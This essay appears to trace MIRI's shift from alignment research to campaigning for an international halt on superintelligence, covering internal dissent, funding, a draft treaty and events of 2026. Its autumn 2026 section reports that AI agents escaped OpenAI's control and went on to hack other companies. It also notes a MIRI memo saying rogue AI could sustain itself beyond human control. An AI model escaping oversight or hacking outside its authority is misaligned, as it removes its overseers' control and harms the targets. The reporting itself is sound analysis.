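Some readers doubted Yudkowsky's credibility. In the discussion on LessWrong, where MIRI (2024) also posted the strategy, a critic wrote that he had no good record of predicting AI progress. Yudkowsky had answered the charge that his views could not be tested by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way, and the critic rejected this answer. Another reader defended it with the example of climate scientists, who can make reasonable predictions for 2100 although nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead. The example shows that such predictions are possible, but climate scientists can check their models against long records, and there is no record of superintelligent AI to check Yudkowsky's predictions against.

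### Objections to the turn

Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, disagreed with the new priorities, and Bourgon printed her dissent in a footnote to the January update. She accepted that communication and policy work could help in the short term, but she thought research was MIRI's comparative advantage in the longer term and wanted more staff for empirical work. MIRI could, for example, work out how regulators should use measurements of AI systems to set safety standards. She thought government science advisers and decision makers at AI companies needed technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, more than the public needed philosophical ones. She also expected influencing the companies and building a research consensus to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

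Bourgon did not answer her in the post, but MIRI adopted part of what she wanted. Within weeks it was recruiting for a new research team to work on the technical side of regulation, with Thiergart as one of the team's first two members. MIRI did not adopt her preference for persuading companies over persuading the public.

Another objection was that MIRI had lost hope of solving alignment too early. One reader guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, many of them from similar intellectual backgrounds. The reader pointed out that late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea of absolute rest, and that Einstein then changed the field very quickly. The reader wanted more people to develop their own approaches and worried that policy work would draw them away.

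This is a good reason to think that alignment might be solvable, and MIRI largely agreed that it was solvable in principle. It is a weaker reason to expect a solution in the nine years or so that MIRI's researchers thought they had, because nobody can predict when someone like Einstein will appear. A halt would also give independent thinkers more time. The objection therefore matters mainly for how many researchers should leave for policy, and much less for whether governments should stop AI development.

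Wei Dai, a longtime critic of MIRI's strategy, raised what is probably the most serious problem. If MIRI staked its case on the difficulty of alignment and researchers then appeared to make progress, it could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. This could happen even if the progress was illusory, since most people could not tell. A reader called orthonormal answered that MIRI should report what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. A MIRI staff member agreed and added that policymakers did not have to accept that a solution was generations away, because they could much more easily confirm that the problem was unsolved and that experts disagreed about how to solve it.

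These replies deal with MIRI's own reputation, but Dai also worried that a prominent mistake by MIRI could discredit other people who called for a pause. He had thought MIRI was overconfident in 2011, when it expected to solve alignment quickly, and now thought it was probably overconfident in the other direction. He estimated a roughly 50% chance of catastrophe from failed alignment, and about the same chance even if alignment succeeded, counting any loss of most of the future's value as a catastrophe. He considered that more than enough to justify a pause. If he was right, MIRI could have argued for a halt from a more modest claim that was less likely to be proved wrong.

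The staff member was reluctant to shift the emphasis to other dangers, especially people misusing AI they controlled, because a government that worried mainly about bad people having superintelligence might decide to build it first. He also thought people were very unlikely to control the first such systems, so the message would be false as well as dangerous.

Other readers worried about morale among researchers. One wrote that MIRI had demoralised young people who might have solved the problem. Another had also found MIRI's loss of hope demoralising but did not blame MIRI, saying that people should do what they think will work and not pretend to believe in something else to keep others motivated.

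MIRI's own staff had also expressed doubt in October about whether a research group could do policy at all. One reader who welcomed the turn wondered whether people recruited for their technical knowledge could adapt to work that needed quite different skills. MIRI responded by hiring new people and relying on partners, which was slow. Duleba reported in May 2024 that staffing was the main thing holding her team back, because few candidates combined excellent writing, careful argument and agreement with MIRI's outlook. That December, in the discussion *What is MIRI currently doing? (2024)*, MIRI's staff said that making the shift was a large part of why 2024 had looked quieter from outside than 2023.

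## What has the new leadership done since 2024?

Most of the people in the 2023 announcement still held the same posts in spring 2026. MIRI's *Team* page listed Bourgon as chief executive, Soares as president, Vermeer as chief operating officer and Rintjema as chief financial officer. Thiergart and Duleba, who had managed MIRI's two main areas of work, were no longer listed. Duleba stayed until at least December 2024, when she helped draft MIRI's year-end update. Thiergart may have left earlier. MIRI's *Our Team*, a staff list from the same month, still named her as research manager, but it may have been out of date, since it also included mathematicians whose team MIRI had parted with that summer. By 2026 Donald Gauvreau managed core communications, Harlan Stewart was head of outreach, and nobody had the title of research manager.

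Bourgon had not joined the board. Its five members were Soares, Yudkowsky, Evans, the MIRI donor Blake Borgeson, and Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality. Duleba had named only the first three in 2023, and it is unclear whether the other two were already directors then. Soares and Yudkowsky now needed a third vote to overrule or dismiss Bourgon. MIRI calls Yudkowsky "Co-Founder" and gives nobody the title of chair. He may well still be chair, since the 2024 list also called him co-founder and omitted the title of chair, which he had taken a year earlier.

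### Agent Foundations leaves MIRI

In June 2024 MIRI announced in its newsletter that it was parting ways with its Agent Foundations team, the mathematicians who continued its best-known research. Senior leaders had considered giving the team a different focus but decided against it. They also rejected making it an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, funded by donations earmarked for it, an arrangement MIRI already had with the research project AI Impacts.

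One reader found it odd that an organisation that wanted a halt would stop supporting Agent Foundations. A halt is useful because it gives people time to do something in particular, the reader argued, so why not sponsor research on problems that somebody will have to solve? A MIRI staff member replied that the leaders collectively did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought its existence did more good than harm. He wrote that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was open to sponsoring more, including work that would be useful only during a halt. The decision therefore reflected the leaders' doubts about this research programme as well as the turn to policy. MIRI attributed it to the senior leadership as a group, so Bourgon's own part in it is unknown.

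Someone who helped the team look for a new home drafted an open letter against the move but later came to support it. An independent group could set its own agenda, raise its own money and leave an organisation that had little hope for its work. Another reader pointed out that it could also approach donors who disliked MIRI's politics. But when a new body, the Agent Foundations Field Network, applied for grants on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, it got relatively little, and individuals were still applying separately.

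Some alignment research continued at MIRI. Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein, both from the mathematical side of its research, were still on the staff list in 2026. Max Harms was working on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that accepts correction from people.

### A draft agreement for a halt

The Technical Governance Team grew from two people in early 2024 to at least five by spring 2026. They included Peter Barnett, one of the researchers Soares had mentored in 2022–2023. The team got its own website, which MIRI (2025) announced in February of that year, and later set up a research fellowship.

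In May 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In the first, governments regulate lightly, much as they do today. In the second, the United States runs a national project to build superintelligence first and control it. In the third, countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The team preferred the fourth, which was to build the off switch that MIRI had been asking for since January 2024 and then use it for an internationally coordinated halt. It considered the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in the other three. The team also used the announcement to advertise for a leader, so it apparently had no permanent head more than a year after MIRI began recruiting for the team.

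That November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out the terms governments would sign. It grew out of an annotated treaty draft that the team had written with Soares and Yudkowsky. The agreement, which might have to last for decades, would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain kinds of AI research, but still let people use current AI systems that are safe.

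Countries might cheat on the agreement or refuse to join it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team addressed both problems in posts on its *MIRI TGT Blog*, where it also compared the signatories to a defensive military coalition. Much of the team's work in 2026 was about detecting cheating. In one project, it studied whether someone could evade a halt by spreading a training run over many hidden sites. In another, it looked at limits on the connections between chips. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data quickly, so if inspectors could confirm that the connections were slow, they would have good reason to believe that nobody was using the chips for training.

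A second problem is that the agreement limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use in training, but better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with fewer operations. The team's own estimate, published in December 2025, is that the number needed might fall by a factor of about sixty each year, much faster than many people had thought. At that rate, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take fewer than 2 × 10^24 a year later, and a fixed limit would soon stop very little. This is presumably a large part of why the agreement also restricts research. Those restrictions look harder to enforce, though, because inspectors can count chips but cannot easily see what a researcher is thinking about.

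With the drafts, MIRI answered the complaint that nobody had described what it was asking for, but they are not evidence that any government wants it. MIRI (2025) said that people in government and at think tanks had found the team's papers useful, that some had called them the best of their kind, and that the team had taken part in the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. But MIRI admitted that it was only beginning to work out which legislative steps politicians could take now.

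### The book and the public campaign

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". In September 2025, he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is just as grim about what superintelligence would do but argues that people can still stop anyone from building it.

The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Ben Bernanke, Yoshua Bengio, a retired three-star general, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon recommended it. Reviewers were divided. Kraus (2025) objected that the book's argument rests on three unsettled questions. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned from it, but had never expected to make a profit.

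The book's clearest political effect was on Brad Sherman, a member of the US House of Representatives. According to MIRI (2026), he held up a copy at a congressional hearing in January and cited it in late February when he announced legislation to keep AI controllable. Sherman may have wanted such a law anyway, but this is a documented case of a legislator using MIRI's work. MIRI welcomed the bill as a good sign but repeated that a national law would not be enough. MIRI also says other members of Congress told it privately that the book had affected their thinking, but outsiders cannot check this.

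MIRI then expanded its communications team from five people to thirteen by March 2026. The most visible result was AI StopWatch, a news channel on which MIRI's writers publish commentary seven days a week, along with a daily digest and a podcast. It covers jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction. According to *Announcing*, the MIRI newsletter that introduced the channel, MIRI hopes people who come for the other subjects will become more willing to listen to its views on the long-term danger. The channel was a partial change of plan, because in December 2025 MIRI had expected to produce less new material in the coming year and help other people use what it already had, although it had also wanted to respond faster to the news.

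MIRI also moved closer to street protest, which it had left to other groups in 2024. When the group Stop the AI Race organised a march in San Francisco in March 2026, several MIRI staff planned to attend and Soares planned to speak. The marchers wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise to pause if every other major lab did the same.

A more conventional advertising campaign followed in November, with a video for cinemas and a website called donotaccept.ai. Bourgon said in its publicity that "the public never agreed to the risks that come with" superintelligence. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, doubted that the video would persuade anyone new, because it never explains what superintelligence is or why it would kill people. The emotional appeal mostly convinces viewers that extinction would be bad, which they already believed. Another reader thought the video was fine, since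 plenty of people already distrust AI companies. The two disagree about how much the audience already knows, which MIRI could test fairly cheaply by showing the video to strangers.

### Who does the talking

Soares expected in 2023 that Bourgon would be better placed than he was to use many of the new political openings. MIRI wrote in late 2025 that both men, along with its governance researchers, had handled most of its contact with policymakers and national security professionals. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that November, and Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft agreement, spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about how to verify limits on AI. Yudkowsky and Soares joined other researchers to brief Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video of the meeting.

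Soares became much more of a public figure than his 2023 statement had suggested he would. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, he appeared in a debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, gave a talk at Harvard and did long interviews with two British outlets. His appearances made MIRI less dependent on Yudkowsky, which had been one of Duleba's aims in 2024, but MIRI achieved this by relying on the book's other author.

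Bourgon's public role was smaller but growing. He went on Fox News to connect Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, to the wider danger. He was also due to debate the policy writer Dean Ball at Yale on whether governments should ban superintelligence, but a travel delay kept Ball away and the organisers turned the event into a conversation. He sits on the executive committee of AI-NC3, an Institute for Security and Technology project on AI in nuclear command and control. In May 2026 the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him whether chip tracking, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China could gain time, and what can be learned from nuclear and chemical weapons about holding a technology back. The host also raised the possibility that fatalism is part of the danger, a subject Bourgon knew from taking over an organisation with low morale.

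### Money

MIRI could afford several years of this work without asking for donations. It had about $20 million in October 2023 and had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year since 2019. It planned a fundraiser for 2024 but dropped it because it had spent less than expected and its investments had done well. MIRI (2024) projected reserves of $16 million at the end of that year, enough for just over two years. It did not know whether the donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund its policy work.

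MIRI's spending rose to about $7.1 million in 2025, and its median projection for 2026 was $8 million. Two years of spending at the projected level would take $16 million, but reserves were heading for $10 million, so MIRI asked for $6 million.

In the discussion under the appeal, some potential donors asked for more detail about outputs, budgets and reasons to give. A MIRI employee, answering in a personal capacity, conceded that he could not offer comparisons that would help an outsider judge the coming projects, because MIRI meant to try things it had never tried. The best evidence he could point to was the book, which had also been new to MIRI and had gone well. The book is fair evidence that MIRI can carry out an unfamiliar project, but little evidence that such projects bring a halt closer, which is what a donor would be paying for.

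MIRI said in the appeal that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. Its conversations with policymakers felt more productive than a year before, but it did not know how far they would lead to action. It wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments worked. By mid-2026 it could cite a survey of opinions before and after Soares's Harvard talk as a sign that the talk had made an impression, but its newsletter gave no figures.

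The appeal brought in $3.4 million, a little over half the goal. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) breaks this down into $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. More than half of the donors were new, but returning donors gave 62% of the direct donations. In early 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to meet the rest of the goal, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million.

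MIRI says the new gifts roughly tripled its reserves. Added to its earlier projection of $10 million, they bring the total to about $26 million, which is somewhat less than triple but more than MIRI had in 2023, and enough for about three years at the projected rate of spending. The new strategy has therefore found funders, but two of them gave $12.9 million, about seven times as much as all the individual donors to the December appeal combined. MIRI still depends financially on a few rich supporters, as it did after the cryptocurrency gifts of 2021.

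### Autumn 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, people inside the AI companies began to say publicly some of what MIRI had been saying. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to MIRI's newsletter. On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recounted that AI agents had escaped from OpenAI's control and by July were hacking other companies. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked for the means to slow down, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026).

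In early September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher formerly of OpenAI, resigned. He feared that the leading companies were racing irresponsibly to build self-improving AI that could threaten humanity. Anthropic's head of alignment shared his concern and admitted that the company had no clear way to align such systems, according to OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). At about the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quoted him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace.

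MIRI welcomed Anthropic's June statement and urged its readers to press their representatives for a halt while the news was fresh. There is no good evidence that MIRI caused any of these events. Its arguments had circulated in the industry for two decades and may well have influenced some of the people involved, but the escape at OpenAI gave the employees a more immediate reason to worry, and Coxon had seen two of the companies from inside. MIRI can claim credit for having a bestselling book, a draft agreement and a larger staff ready when the public became interested.

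Soares published an essay, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026), in Zeteo on September 15. MIRI then issued a policy statement written by Scher, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf. Scher began by noting that MIRI had warned of extinction for over two decades and that the policy world had only recently become aware of the danger. The joint endorsement fits the shared leadership that Duleba described in 2023. It also shows how central the governance researchers had become, since one of them wrote the statement and the founder endorsed it. In a later memo, MIRI argued against the idea that people could simply shut down a rogue AI, because such systems would probably soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control.

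Like MIRI, Miotti (2026) called for a ban, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in *TIME* that September. World leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination the same week. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wanted practical measures. The United States and China also began a dialogue on AI in September, and six AI companies signed an accord with the White House in October, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

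MIRI wants AI development to stop altogether until someone has solved alignment. No government had agreed to such a halt by December 2026, and OpenAI had released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, within about a week of Coxon's resignation. The slowdown that Pachocki hoped for would be voluntary and would last until the labs had agreed on shared safety standards.
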